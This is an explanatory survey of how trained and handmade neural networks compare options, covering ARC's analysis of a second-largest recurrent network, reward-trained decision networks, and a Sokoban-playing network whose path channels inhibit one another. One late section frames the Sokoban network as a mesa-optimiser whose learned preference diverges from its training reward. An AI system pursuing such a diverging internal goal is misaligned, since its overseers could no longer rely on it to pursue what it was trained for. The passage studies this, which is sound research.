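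The network needs two neurons to track the maximum because a single unit cannot compute an increase and add it to the old maximum in the same step. It stores the increase and the old maximum in separate neurons and adds them when the next number arrives. As a result, neuron 2 always holds the maximum of every number except the newest.

### Maxima that leave out one number

Three more neurons build on this pair:

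n₇ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

n₆ ← ReLU(n₂ − x)

n₁ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Neuron 7 holds the amount by which the newest number falls short of the running maximum. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison using only neuron 2, which does not yet include the previous number, so neuron 6 holds the maximum of the list without the previous number, minus the newest number. ARC calls this kind of quantity a leave-one-out maximum.

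Neuron 1 uses a maximum that leaves out a number one step further back. Before the new number arrives, n₆ − n₇ is the change in the maximum from leaving out the number before the latest one. Adding this change to the running maximum, n₂ + n₄, gives the maximum without that number, which is two steps back once the new number arrives.

The table traces all five neurons on the list 2, 5, 1, 4, with the weights rounded to whole numbers.

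| Input | n₂ | n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the last input, neuron 7 holds 5 − 4 = 1. Neuron 6 leaves out the input 1, which doesn't change the maximum, so it also holds 1. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5, so the maximum drops to 4 and the neuron holds 4 − 4 = 0. Because neurons 7 and 1 differ, the largest number must have arrived two steps ago. Because neuron 1 holds 0, no number except the 5 is larger than the 4, so the 4 is the second largest.

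This network learns a more direct comparison than the four-number transformer does, because neuron 4 subtracts the running maximum from the newest number and the other three neurons subtract the newest number from an earlier maximum. Training produced an approximate version of the pairwise formula, which nobody had built into the network.

### A handmade network with 22 units

The step from neuron 6 to neuron 1 can be repeated. Another neuron with the same weights, but with neuron 1 in place of neuron 6, would leave out the number from three steps back, and so on to the start of the list. ARC generalised this idea to design a 22-unit network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

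The ten maxima give the position of the largest number and the value of the second largest, but not the second largest's position. For example, the lists 4, 5, 1, 2 and 1, 5, 4, 2 both have the leave-one-out maxima 5, 4, 5, 5 and both end in 2, but the second-largest number is in position 1 in the first list and position 3 in the second. A network that outputs that position must therefore also retain some information from its earlier comparisons.

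Another limit is that the ReLU keeps these maxima from falling below zero. If fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, the second-largest is negative, so no leave-one-out maximum can equal it. This happens in about 1.1% of random lists (11 in 1,024) and may account for most of the handmade network's errors.

The handmade network uses leave-one-out maxima to find the second-largest number accurately, but the trained network may not work the same way. The trained network has 16 units instead of 22, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade design.

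### What the five neurons leave unexplained

Most of the other eleven neurons have many sizeable connections. Neurons 2 and 4 were easy to isolate because nearly all their incoming weights are close to zero. ARC found no comparably short description for a neuron that receives substantial input from ten others.

The formulas for the five explained neurons are also only approximate, and their errors build up. If neuron 2 kept 98% of the running maximum at each step instead of all of it, the stored value would shrink by about a sixth over nine steps. The largest of ten random numbers is about 1.54 on average, so the loss would be about 0.26. The second- and third-largest are only about 0.35 apart on average, so an error of this size could easily matter. It would also spread, because neuron 1 depends on four other neurons, each with its own errors. ARC does not track these errors in its analysis.

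For these reasons, the analysis does not give an estimate of the network's accuracy. Someone who knew only the five formulas could not tell that the network is right on 95.3% of lists rather than 90% or 99%. Sampling can estimate the accuracy with little computation by modern standards. Running the network on 10,000 lists takes about 29 million multiplications, and the result is typically within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy.

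ARC has posed a public challenge to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC proposes adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. It expects a solution to need both the search for meaningful neurons and the checking of regions, in a mostly automated form.

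### Readers' attempts

Several readers have since examined the network. Martin Keane sorted its neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons, "bridge" neurons and three special cases (neurons 2, 4 and 9). Ablating almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy, so the eleven neurons that ARC could not explain are necessary. Keane also found that neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, as ARC's formula implies.

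To simplify the problem, Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero. The comparators' response depended on the order of the two numbers. If the second-largest number came first, the larger one pushed every comparator down to zero when it arrived. If the largest came first, some comparators stayed active and others fell to zero, in a different pattern for each number of steps between the two.

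ARC's formulas suggest why. Neurons 7, 6 and 1 all subtract the newest number, so a new maximum sets all three to zero, as the 5 does in the table above. A new second-largest number sets to zero only the neurons whose formulas leave out the maximum, as the 4 does with neuron 1. Which neuron falls to zero therefore depends on how long ago the maximum arrived. Another reader described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 similarly, using the running maximum, the running second-largest value and the time since the maximum.

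Keane also proposed an explanation for how the network tracks position without a counter. The state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert its angle into scores for the positions. The angle thus tracks the time since a number arrived. A second pattern, about a quarter of the size, separates the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest. If the largest came first, this pattern lowers the score of the earlier position and raises that of the later one. The effects are reversed if the largest came later.

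Keane's later analysis uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. The active units are quite predictable after a large input, so the remaining steps can be combined into one matrix. The size of this matrix's largest eigenvalue measures how much the matrix stretches its dominant direction. It was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second largest came first, so the network processes the two orders quite differently.

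These findings cover more of the network than ARC's five neurons, but they do not meet the challenge. The network is always right on lists with only two non-zero numbers, so its errors on ordinary lists must involve the other eight numbers, which are zero in Keane's simplified lists. Keane also found many of the regularities by watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to derive them from the weights.

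### Progress on estimating without sampling

ARC's main advance since then concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) gives the full method behind the result on feedforward networks mentioned earlier. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the units' activities layer by layer. The simplest version tracks little more than the averages. Versions that use more compute add the covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together, and then higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the activities depart from a normal distribution.

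For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed to reach the same error. The advantage grows with width. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the computation grows more slowly than sampling's by a factor equal to the width. Their proof covers polynomial activation functions but not the ReLU.

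The 432-parameter network is a poor fit for this method, partly because it is so narrow. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to

(L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of statistics that the method tracks. With four layers of 256 units, L/n is 1/64, so each extra order could cut the error sharply. If each of the ten steps counts as a layer, the AlgZoo network has an L/n of 10/16, and extra orders would help much less. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step and the conjecture is about layers with independent weights.

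The larger obstacle is that the network is trained. ARC explains that its method tracks the lowest-order departures from a normal distribution, but particular higher-order ones can matter much more in a trained network. This probably applies to the five neurons described above, since they all depend on the same few large inputs. ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which departures to track, and updating this advice at each step of training.

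No one has yet worked out what such advice should look like. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview from June 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. The researcher added that good examples in simple models would be a big step forward and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

*Returning to ARC* (2026), a statement by ARC's returning executive director, describes the programme as a bet that explaining what a network does is not much harder than finding the network by training. It puts the chance that the bet is right below 50%, and says that if the bet is wrong, ARC could well find out within six to twelve months.

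## Recurrent networks trained on two-choice decisions

Neuroscientists also train recurrent networks to choose, usually between two options whose evidence is noisy and arrives over time, and compare the results with recordings from animals doing the same task. These networks start with random weights, so any inhibition between options has to come from training, whereas the hand-designed attractor and accumulator models described earlier have it built in.

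### The task

In the classic version of the task, an animal watches a cloud of dots. Some drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the animal reports the direction of the drift. A network instead receives two noisy numbers, one for each direction. The coherence is the difference between the two numbers without the noise, and the choice is easier when it is larger.

A harder version adds a second pair of inputs, such as for red and green dots, and a cue indicating whether motion or colour counts. The same stimulus can require "left" under one cue and "right" under the other, so the network has to ignore the irrelevant pair and give one response at the end. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) included both versions among its five tasks and used networks of 64 units. Each network also received a fixation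 signal, which marks when to wait.

### Two solutions with the same choices

Call the evidence arriving for the two options I₁ and I₂, and the activities of the two units that collect it y₁ and y₂. One solution is mutual inhibition, as in the leaky competing accumulator, here with leak k and inhibition w:

y₁ ← y₁ + I₁ − k·y₁ − w·y₂

y₂ ← y₂ + I₂ − k·y₂ − w·y₁

The other solution is to subtract at the input. Each unit receives its own evidence minus u times the evidence for the other option, and the units do not affect each other:

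y₁ ← y₁ + I₁ − u·I₂

y₂ ← y₂ + I₂ − u·I₁

Now take the difference d = y₁ − y₂ in each case:

mutual inhibition: d ← (1 + w − k)·d + (I₁ − I₂)

subtraction: d ← d + (1 + u)·(I₁ − I₂)

If w equals k, both differences are running totals of I₁ − I₂, apart from the constant factor 1 + u. The table shows three steps of evidence with k = w = 0.5 and u = 1.

| Evidence | Mutual inhibition: y₁, y₂ | Difference | Subtraction: y₁, y₂ | Difference |
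|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2 | 2, −2 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| 4, 2 | 4.5, 1.5 | 3 | 3, −3 | 6 |

The negative values represent activity below a resting level, because a ReLU unit's activity cannot be negative. Noise in the evidence enters both differences in the same way. Two such networks that receive the same noisy evidence and respond at the same moment will therefore make the same choice on every trial, including the trials they get wrong.

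Bogacz, Brown and colleagues showed in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that both arrangements can reduce to the diffusion model, which makes the most accurate choices possible in a given time. Mutual inhibition does so only when leak and inhibition are equal and fairly strong. A training signal that depends only on the final choice therefore does little to favor one arrangement over the other.

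### Inhibition that emerged from reward

Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained networks of 250 ReLU units on the task with and without a cue. Some networks learned from reward alone, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), and others learned by supervision, with the correct output given at every step. Training stopped at 95% accuracy. Neither method specified which units should represent which option or how the units should connect.

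To find groups of units, Kononov and colleagues held each stimulus on until the network's activity settled. They did this for a 44-by-44 grid of coherences, under both cues, and recorded when each unit was active. They then assigned every unit to whichever of four idealised patterns it matched best:

- silent throughout
- active when the relevant evidence favours the first option
- active when it favours the second option
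- active for any relevant evidence

Sorting the weights of a reward-trained network by group showed the wiring of a winner-take-all circuit, in which the units for each option excited one another and inhibited the units for the other option.

Kononov and colleagues also found two stable states in their trained networks, one for each choice, as in Wang's 2002 attractor model. Accuracy rose above 50% during training, when these states and the two opposing populations appeared. The populations were about equal in size after reward training and uneven after supervised training. Before the decision, the network held the evidence as a position on a continuous surface. When the evidence was weak, activity in the reward-trained networks often kept oscillating without exactly repeating, whereas the supervised networks almost always settled to a fixed point.

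These findings do not establish that mutual inhibition makes the choice. Kononov and colleagues did not perturb their networks, and the interventions they propose for future work concern the oscillations. Opposing populations would also appear in a network that subtracts one value from the other at the input, because y₁ and y₂ would still respond to opposite evidence. The two stable states do need feedback through the recurrent weights, but a network could subtract first and use mutual inhibition only to hold the result. Cutting only the negative weights between the populations would directly test whether the inhibition makes the choice.

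*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) describes other reward-trained networks, which learned to trade speed for accuracy and to reverse their choices when new evidence arrived. Their internal activity resembled recordings from primates. One would expect both behaviours from a competition, but an accumulator that subtracts at the input can also reverse its choice when its running total changes sign, so reversals do not identify the mechanism.

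### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, went further in testing what the connections do. They trained networks of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, to choose left or right by motion or by colour. They then looked for a circuit of eight nodes that could account for the activity of all 50 units:

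y ≈ Q·x

rate of change of x = −x + ReLU(w·x + w_in·u)

output = w_out·x

Here y is the activity of the large network, x is the activity of the eight nodes and u is the input. Two nodes stand for the cues, four for the evidence (left motion, right motion, red and green) and two for the choices. Each column of Q is the pattern across the 50 units that corresponds to one node. The fitting procedure adjusts Q and all the small circuit's weights together to reproduce both the large network's activity and the correct outputs. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variation in activity on test data.

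Langdon and Engel single out eight connections. Four excitatory connections run from each evidence node to the choice it supports, so right motion and red excite "right", while left motion and green excite "left". Four inhibitory connections run from each cue node to the two evidence nodes that are irrelevant under that cue. For example, the motion cue inhibits red and green.

This inhibition runs from the cue to the irrelevant evidence and weakens red and green alike, whichever is stronger. None of the eight connections links the two choice nodes, so neither choice directly inhibits the other. The inhibition determines which pair of numbers the network compares, but does not explain how the network compares them. Ordinary code outside the network then reads the choice from the sign of the difference between the two outputs. Training does push the outputs apart, however, with targets of 1.2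 for the right choice and 0.2 for the wrong one.

A good fit could describe the wrong mechanism, so Langdon and Engel checked the circuit against the large network's weights, which the fitting procedure had not used. If the circuit is right, multiplying the network's weight matrix by Q on one side and Q's transpose on the other should give the circuit's weights. The two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.89.

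They also used Q to translate changes in the small circuit into changes in the large one. Altering the connection from node j to node i corresponds to adding a multiple of qᵢqⱼᵀ to the large weight matrix, where qᵢ and qⱼ are columns of Q. This changes many weights slightly, in one fixed pattern. The small circuit correctly predicted the effects of two such changes:

| Connection weakened | Effect on the large network |
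|---|---|
| Motion cue inhibiting red and green | Colour influences choices when only motion should count |
| Red exciting "right" | Fewer "right" choices when colour counts |

Another experiment explains why earlier studies had found little suppression of irrelevant evidence. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder that read the motion coherence from the network's activity about equally well whether or not motion was relevant. Stimulating the network along the decoder's direction hardly changed its choices, but equally strong stimulation along the small circuit's motion direction did change them. The network's activity therefore contained irrelevant motion information that did not drive its choices.

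Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from different starting points and found three clusters of circuits, all with inhibition from the cue. They also fitted the model to recordings from two monkeys and found a similar pattern. They could not perturb the animals' neurons, but irrelevant evidence was less suppressed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, as the mechanism predicts.

### Changing both inputs at once

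Langdon and Engel's stimuli could not separate mutual inhibition from subtraction, because more evidence for one option always meant less for the other. Before a fixed baseline and noise are added, a coherence of m gives inputs of (1 + m)/2 and (1 − m)/2, which sum to 1. For example, a coherence of 0.2 gives 0.6 and 0.4.

Because the two inputs have a fixed total, either one determines the other, and a network can choose correctly without comparing them. It could test whether one input exceeds ½. Using both inputs would only help it average out the noise. In two of the three clusters, the circuits did represent one side's evidence more strongly than the other's.

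Raising both inputs by the same amount would be more informative. Suppose each of the two networks in the table above responds as soon as one of its units reaches a threshold, which is 8 for mutual inhibition and 5 for subtraction.

| Evidence at every step | Mutual inhibition responds after | Subtraction responds after |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5 | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| 7, 6 | 3 steps | 5 steps |

The subtracting network receives a difference of 1 in both cases, so its response doesn't change. Under mutual inhibition the difference also grows by 1 per step, but both units are more active, so the leader reaches its threshold sooner. With noisy evidence, the mutually inhibiting network would also make more mistakes, since it averages over fewer steps. If the response comes at a fixed time, as in most trained networks, the choices stay the same, and the two mechanisms have to be distinguished by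 their activity. A speed-up would rule out only complete subtraction, because if u is below 1, part of the common increase remains after subtraction.

People's choices depend on more than the difference in value between the options. According to *Breaking the tug-of-war*, a chapter on how people choose between options of different value, the diffusion model has trouble explaining why the options' individual values affect the speed of choice. This is evidence against complete subtraction in people, but it doesn't show that mutual inhibition takes its place.

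### Adding more options

With two options, a single difference contains everything needed for the choice. With four, the network needs at least three differences, and the way it combines them matters. One natural extension of subtraction gives each unit its own evidence minus the average of its rivals':

Iᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ

*Disentangling Decision Models* describes an experiment designed to distinguish this rule from mutual inhibition. Eight students saw four flickering grey patches and picked the brightest. In the hard condition, the second-brightest patch was brighter and the other two were darker, so the total brightness stayed the same.

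| Patch | Brightness, easy | Brightness, hard | After subtraction, easy | After subtraction, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Runner-up | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Each of the others | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.13 |

Under subtraction, the brightest patch's input stays the same and the runner-up's increases. The runner-up then reaches the threshold first more often on trials when the brightest patch is slow, so the average response should get faster. Under mutual inhibition, the average response should get slower. Inhibition soon pushes the two weakest patches to zero, where making them darker has no further effect, while the stronger runner-up continues to inhibit the brightest patch.

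The students slowed from 1.11 to 1.21 seconds, and their accuracy fell from 96% to 83%. In a version with flashing lights, six other students picked the light that flashed most often and slowed from 1.22 to 1.31 seconds.

These results rule out subtraction of the average rival, but not every form of subtraction. A rule that subtracts only the strongest rival would give the brightest patch an input of 0.20 in the easy condition and 0.10 in the hard one, so it would also predict slower responses in the hard condition. The results also do not specifically support mutual inhibition, because the model that fitted the brightness data best has accumulators that never affect one another. It compares them only in its stopping rule, which triggers a response when the leader is far enough ahead of the runner-up.

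Studies of moving dots have also used more than two options. Niwa and Ditterich modelled choices among three directions with three accumulators, each inhibited by the evidence for the other two, as *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* recounts. Churchland and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys choosing among four directions. The neurons started from a lower firing rate than with two directions, according to *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*. The researchers interpreted this as a lower starting point for accumulating evidence, which is compatible with either solution.

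The trained networks of Kononov and colleagues and of Langdon and Engel chose between only two options, so these experiments on people and monkeys have no counterpart in those networks. But in a network, one can give the weaker option a head start by adding activity directly to its units. This slows the rise of the stronger option's activity under mutual inhibition but doesn't affect it under subtraction at the input.

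## A Sokoban-playing recurrent network that chooses between two box paths

Kononov and colleagues found opposing populations of units in their trained networks but did not cut the inhibition between them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They traced the inhibition between competing moves to particular weights, then cut it by setting those weights to zero.

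### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used here have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The player gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

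Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), which examined whether a network without a built-in model of its environment can learn to plan. The network has three recurrent layers, which run three times for each move in the game. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a 1.29-million-parameter version for two billion steps, using only the game's rewards. This version solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 42.8% of a much harder set.

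Each layer has 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The layer updates a square using the values on that square and its eight neighbours, weighted by a 3-by-3 table called a kernel. Each connection between channels has its own kernel, which the network applies in the same way at every square.

### Channels that hold a path

Some of these channels store the moves the network is going to make. If a "right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network will push a box on that square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. Twenty of the network's 96 channels stand for pushes in a single direction: three for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. When the researchers edited the box channels to impose a different move, the network made that move in 86.3% of tests, so these channels affect its moves.

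A path starts as short fragments next to the boxes and the targets. Kernels extend each fragment one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, until the two ends meet. The kernels that extend a path in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so a path usually turns only where it cannot continue straight.

Several fragments can grow at once. If two of them require different pushes from the same square, the network has to choose between them.

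### How one direction wins

At each square, the short-term path channels for different directions inhibit one another, and channels for the same direction reinforce one another. The inhibition acts partly through a gate. Leaving out what the layer stores from earlier steps, a channel's new activation at a square is approximately

h = o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where i and o lie between −1 and 1, μ is a constant, and j is a sigmoid gate between 0 and 1. An active "right" channel adds a large negative number to the input of the "down" channel's gate. If that lowers the input from 3 to −3, for example, j drops from 0.95 to 0.05, and hardly any of i gets through.

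A toy version with one number for each direction shows why a small lead is enough. Let σ be the sigmoid, and let both directions follow

down ← σ(6·down − 6·right)

right ← σ(6·right − 6·down)

The last two columns show the same start with the inhibition removed, so that each direction only reinforces itself.

| Round | Down | Right | Down, no inhibition | Right, no inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
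| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference grows from round to round, as it does in MAXNET, but here the winner ends near full strength because it also excites itself. You can't tell from its final activation how large its lead was at the start.

At an exact tie, the toy version would stay at 0.5 and 0.5 forever. The trained network avoids this because its kernels have different weights for different directions. In the toy version, if "right" inhibits "down" with a weight of 5 instead of 6, "down" wins from an equal start. Two paths that are equally good on the board therefore need not be tied inside the network, and the winner depends on the weights that training happened to produce.

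### Why long-term channels are exempt

Only the short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, compete this way. Seven of the twenty box channels are long-term and represent pushes about 10 to 50 steps ahead. These must not compete, because a plan can require two different pushes from the same square at different times.

Suppose a box has to go right from a square now, and a box has to go down from the same square later. The short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive, while a long-term channel stores the later push. After the push to the right, the "right" channel switches off, the gate of the short-term "down" channel opens, and the stored push moves from the long-term channel into the short-term one. If the long-term channels also inhibited one another, the first push could erase the second from the plan.

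In this situation, the inhibition determines which push the network makes first. The network will make both pushes, and the losing direction is no worse than the winning one.

### Two equally good paths

To test the inhibition, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. At first both paths are about equally active. During the first two steps, the slightly stronger path, which starts with "down", increases its lead and switches the other off.

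The researchers then set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero and ran the level again. This time both paths stayed active. If the losing path's activation merely faded with time, it would have faded without those kernels too, so the connections between the two directions must be what removes it.

The paths compete at single squares, so no part of the network has to add up a score for a whole path. The two paths here separate at the box's square, and competition there is enough to choose between them. Paths that begin with the same push must compete at the later square where they separate.

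This demonstration uses a single purpose-built level and measures the activity of the path channels, not the quality of play. The network has to output one move even when two paths are active, so it uses other channels to compute where the player must walk. Those for each direction inhibit the next-move channels for the other three directions. The final layers then score each possible move.

The player's route can be less settled than the box's. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for the player. The network took three steps to the right, went back to the start, then went left. When the researchers edited its state at the first step to favour one route, it followed that route without turning back.

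### Inhibition in other training runs

The inhibition appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the average weight between channels of the same direction ("self") and between channels of different directions ("cross"), and combined them into

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure rose from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of the two billion training steps. It reaches +1 as soon as the self weights are positive and the cross weights are negative, however small they are. The rise therefore shows when the weights took on these signs, but not that the competition was already strong. The weights kept growing afterwards, to about 0.5 for self and −0.2 for cross.

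Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also developed short-term and long-term path channels. An automatic method labelled their channels by how well each one predicted future moves. Most of the networks had positive weights within a direction and negative or weaker weights between directions. The competition is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run, although the comparison covers only the weights, not the ablation.

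### Making the network take the longer path

The network chooses the path with the stronger activation, even if the other path is better. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two paths from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They set the network's starting state to represent part of each path, and varied how much was missing.

| Missing from the 13-square path | Missing from the 7-square path | Path chosen |
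|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 2 squares | 13 squares |
| 3 squares | 2 squares | 7 squares |

When both paths were two squares from the target, both reached it, but the longer one had a higher activation when it arrived because the straight-line kernels had extended it. When the longer path had one more square to go, the network chose the shorter one.

The rewards would favour the shorter path in both cases. Training discounted future rewards by 3% per step. If this box finishes the level and each square takes one step, the short path is worth about 8.5 points at the start and the long one about 6.5.

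In normal play, the network still usually finds the shortest path. Both ends of a path grow one square per convolution, so a shorter path tends to connect sooner and then suppress the others before they are complete. Only the artificial head start breaks this usual link between a path's length and when it connects.

Breadth-first search, a standard route-finding algorithm, works similarly. It explores outwards one step at a time and stops when it reaches the goal. The route it finds is the shortest, although it never compares the lengths of two complete routes. It too would return the longer route if someone had already filled in most of it.

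The larger weights for straight lines also make some sense in Sokoban, because a path with fewer corners often takes fewer steps, even when it has as many squares. After pushing a box to the right, the player stands to its left and needs at least two extra steps to get above it and push it down. But these kernels don't adjust the preference to the number of steps that a corner adds on a particular board.

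### Blocked paths

The path channels do carry one kind of information about a path's quality, which is whether it is blocked. In a larger test level, a path growing backwards from a target reached a fork. The straight continuation won because its weights were larger, but it led to a wall. Path channels take negative values at walls, and the same kernels that extend a path carried these values back to the fork. This lowered the activation of the straight direction, so the other direction took over and led to a solution.

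When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, the network drew a path through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at places where a path's activation had dropped sharply next to a square with a negative value. The change prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower rate in short-term channels is unsurprising, since negative values there can also come from the competition between directions.

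In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) saw similar revisions in a separately trained network of the same design. They read the network's intended pushes with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its activations. In one level, the plan first followed an attractive route that turned out to be impossible, then changed to a longer one. Bush and colleagues count this as evaluating a plan, which their definition of planning requires. However, rejecting an impossible path is a weaker achievement than ranking two possible ones, as in the case of the 13-square path.

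### Whether the activations are values

In planning algorithms, a value function estimates how much future reward each option will bring. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations of the path channels play this role, because they gather information along a path and determine which path the network keeps. In slides for the same work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

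Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the activations differ from the values that the training rewards would imply, but they call the differences benign. The rewards include a penalty for every step, whereas the activations do not encode path length. Any preference for short paths comes from how the kernels extend them.

That seems fair on boards of the size used in training, but the differences matter more on larger boards. In a 40-by-40 level, the activations fade before a path grows beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the network fails. A discount of 3% per step would still leave 63% of a reward after 15 steps, so the activations fade faster than the discount would predict. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 lets the network solve the level without any change to the rewards.

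In the two-path experiment, both runs used the same board and the same two paths, so each path had the same value in both. Only the number of squares still to be drawn differed, and this changed which path won. The competition therefore compares how far the computation has progressed along each path and how strong the activation is when it arrives. In ordinary levels this is a good substitute for comparing path quality, but it is not an estimate of reward.

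The network also has an output, called the critic, that does estimate reward. It guides training and gives a single number for the whole position. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict this number. Probes that could use the whole board explained at least 97.7% of its variation, while probes restricted to one square explained between 41.0% and 79.2%. They looked for signs that the single-square probes were reading the values of different paths and found none. They think the critic mostly counts the squares the player will step on, and this count nearly determines the remaining reward. If so, the network does represent the total length of its plan, but the competition between paths does not seem to use it.

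### The claim that the network is an optimiser

The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The researchers had not yet found two plans represented at the same time or a mechanism for choosing between them. The later work found both, so the remaining disagreement is over what counts as evaluating a plan. The two-path experiment is evidence against search if "highest value" means the highest expected reward, but the network does search if the value can be any internal score that usually favours good plans.

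Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself optimises for some goal. Such a system matters for AI safety because its goal could differ from the one it was trained on. The network's preference for whichever path connects first is a small, visible case of such a difference.

The label "learned optimizer" tells us more when it is defined strictly. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier project from the same research programme, on a network that solves mazes. At each junction, this network marks the way back as a dead end if all the branches are dead ends, and as open otherwise. The write-up calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that the range of goals it can pursue is very limited. Its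 mazes have no loops, so there is only one route between any two points. The label fits the Sokoban network better because that network builds competing paths and removes all but one.

How the network chooses is only partly understood. It sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan to save steps, and the competition between directions does not explain when it switches. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which path wins even when the best path stays the same.

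## Which observations would show that a network compares its options

When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two push directions, both paths stayed active. Few of the other cases have such a direct test. The table compares the cases. For hand-designed networks, the last column follows from the formulas. A dash means no experiment covers the point.

| Case | Where the scores are | What relates them | Near a tie | With more options | What ablation destroys |
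|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXNET | Unit activities | Units inhibit one another | Settles more slowly | Needs weaker inhibition, so settles more slowly | The single winner: every unit keeps its starting activity |
| ReLU tournament | Sums of hidden units | ReLU of a difference | Stays exact | Needs more layers | The comparison: without ReLU(a − b), the result is always b |
| Four-number transformer | Attention scores | Softmax, then the highest output score | Repeated runners-up can win | The largest number loses weight | Nothing, when only the effect of position goes |
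| Max-retrieval head | Attention scores | Softmax | Blends items or ranks them wrongly | Accuracy falls towards guessing | – |
| Compiled counting program | A table of pairs, then ranks | Comparison of every pair | Tied items share rank 0 | Exact up to its maximum length | The ranks, if the first head goes |
| List sorter | Attention scores | Softmax, given the last number written | Needs steeper scores | Numbers lie closer together | Some confidence but no accuracy, if the suppressing head goes |
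| Filter heads | Attention scores | A condition in the query, then softmax | – | – | Most of the ability to pick an item |
| Second-largest recurrent network | Running and leave-one-out maxima | Subtraction inside units | The two-number version makes its errors here | Each network handles one length | Much of the accuracy, for almost any neuron |
| Two-choice networks | Two opposing populations | Mutual inhibition or subtraction at the input | Activity may keep oscillating | Only two options | – |
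| Sokoban network | Path channels at each square | Inhibition between directions | The slightly stronger path wins | At most four directions per square | The single winner: both paths stay active |

In four of the ten rows, softmax relates the scores to one another. Softmax is part of the architecture, so some apparent signs of comparison would also appear in an untrained network.

### Competition that needs no training

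Raising one score in a softmax lowers every other weight. If items i and j have weights wᵢ and wⱼ, a small increase in j's score changes i's weight at the rate

−wᵢ · wⱼ

Raising one score lowers the softmax weight of every other option, whatever the scores are, even in an attention head with random parameters. In the list 2, 5, 1, 4, the 5 has a weight of 0.70 at temperature 1. If the 4 becomes another 5, that weight drops to 0.48.

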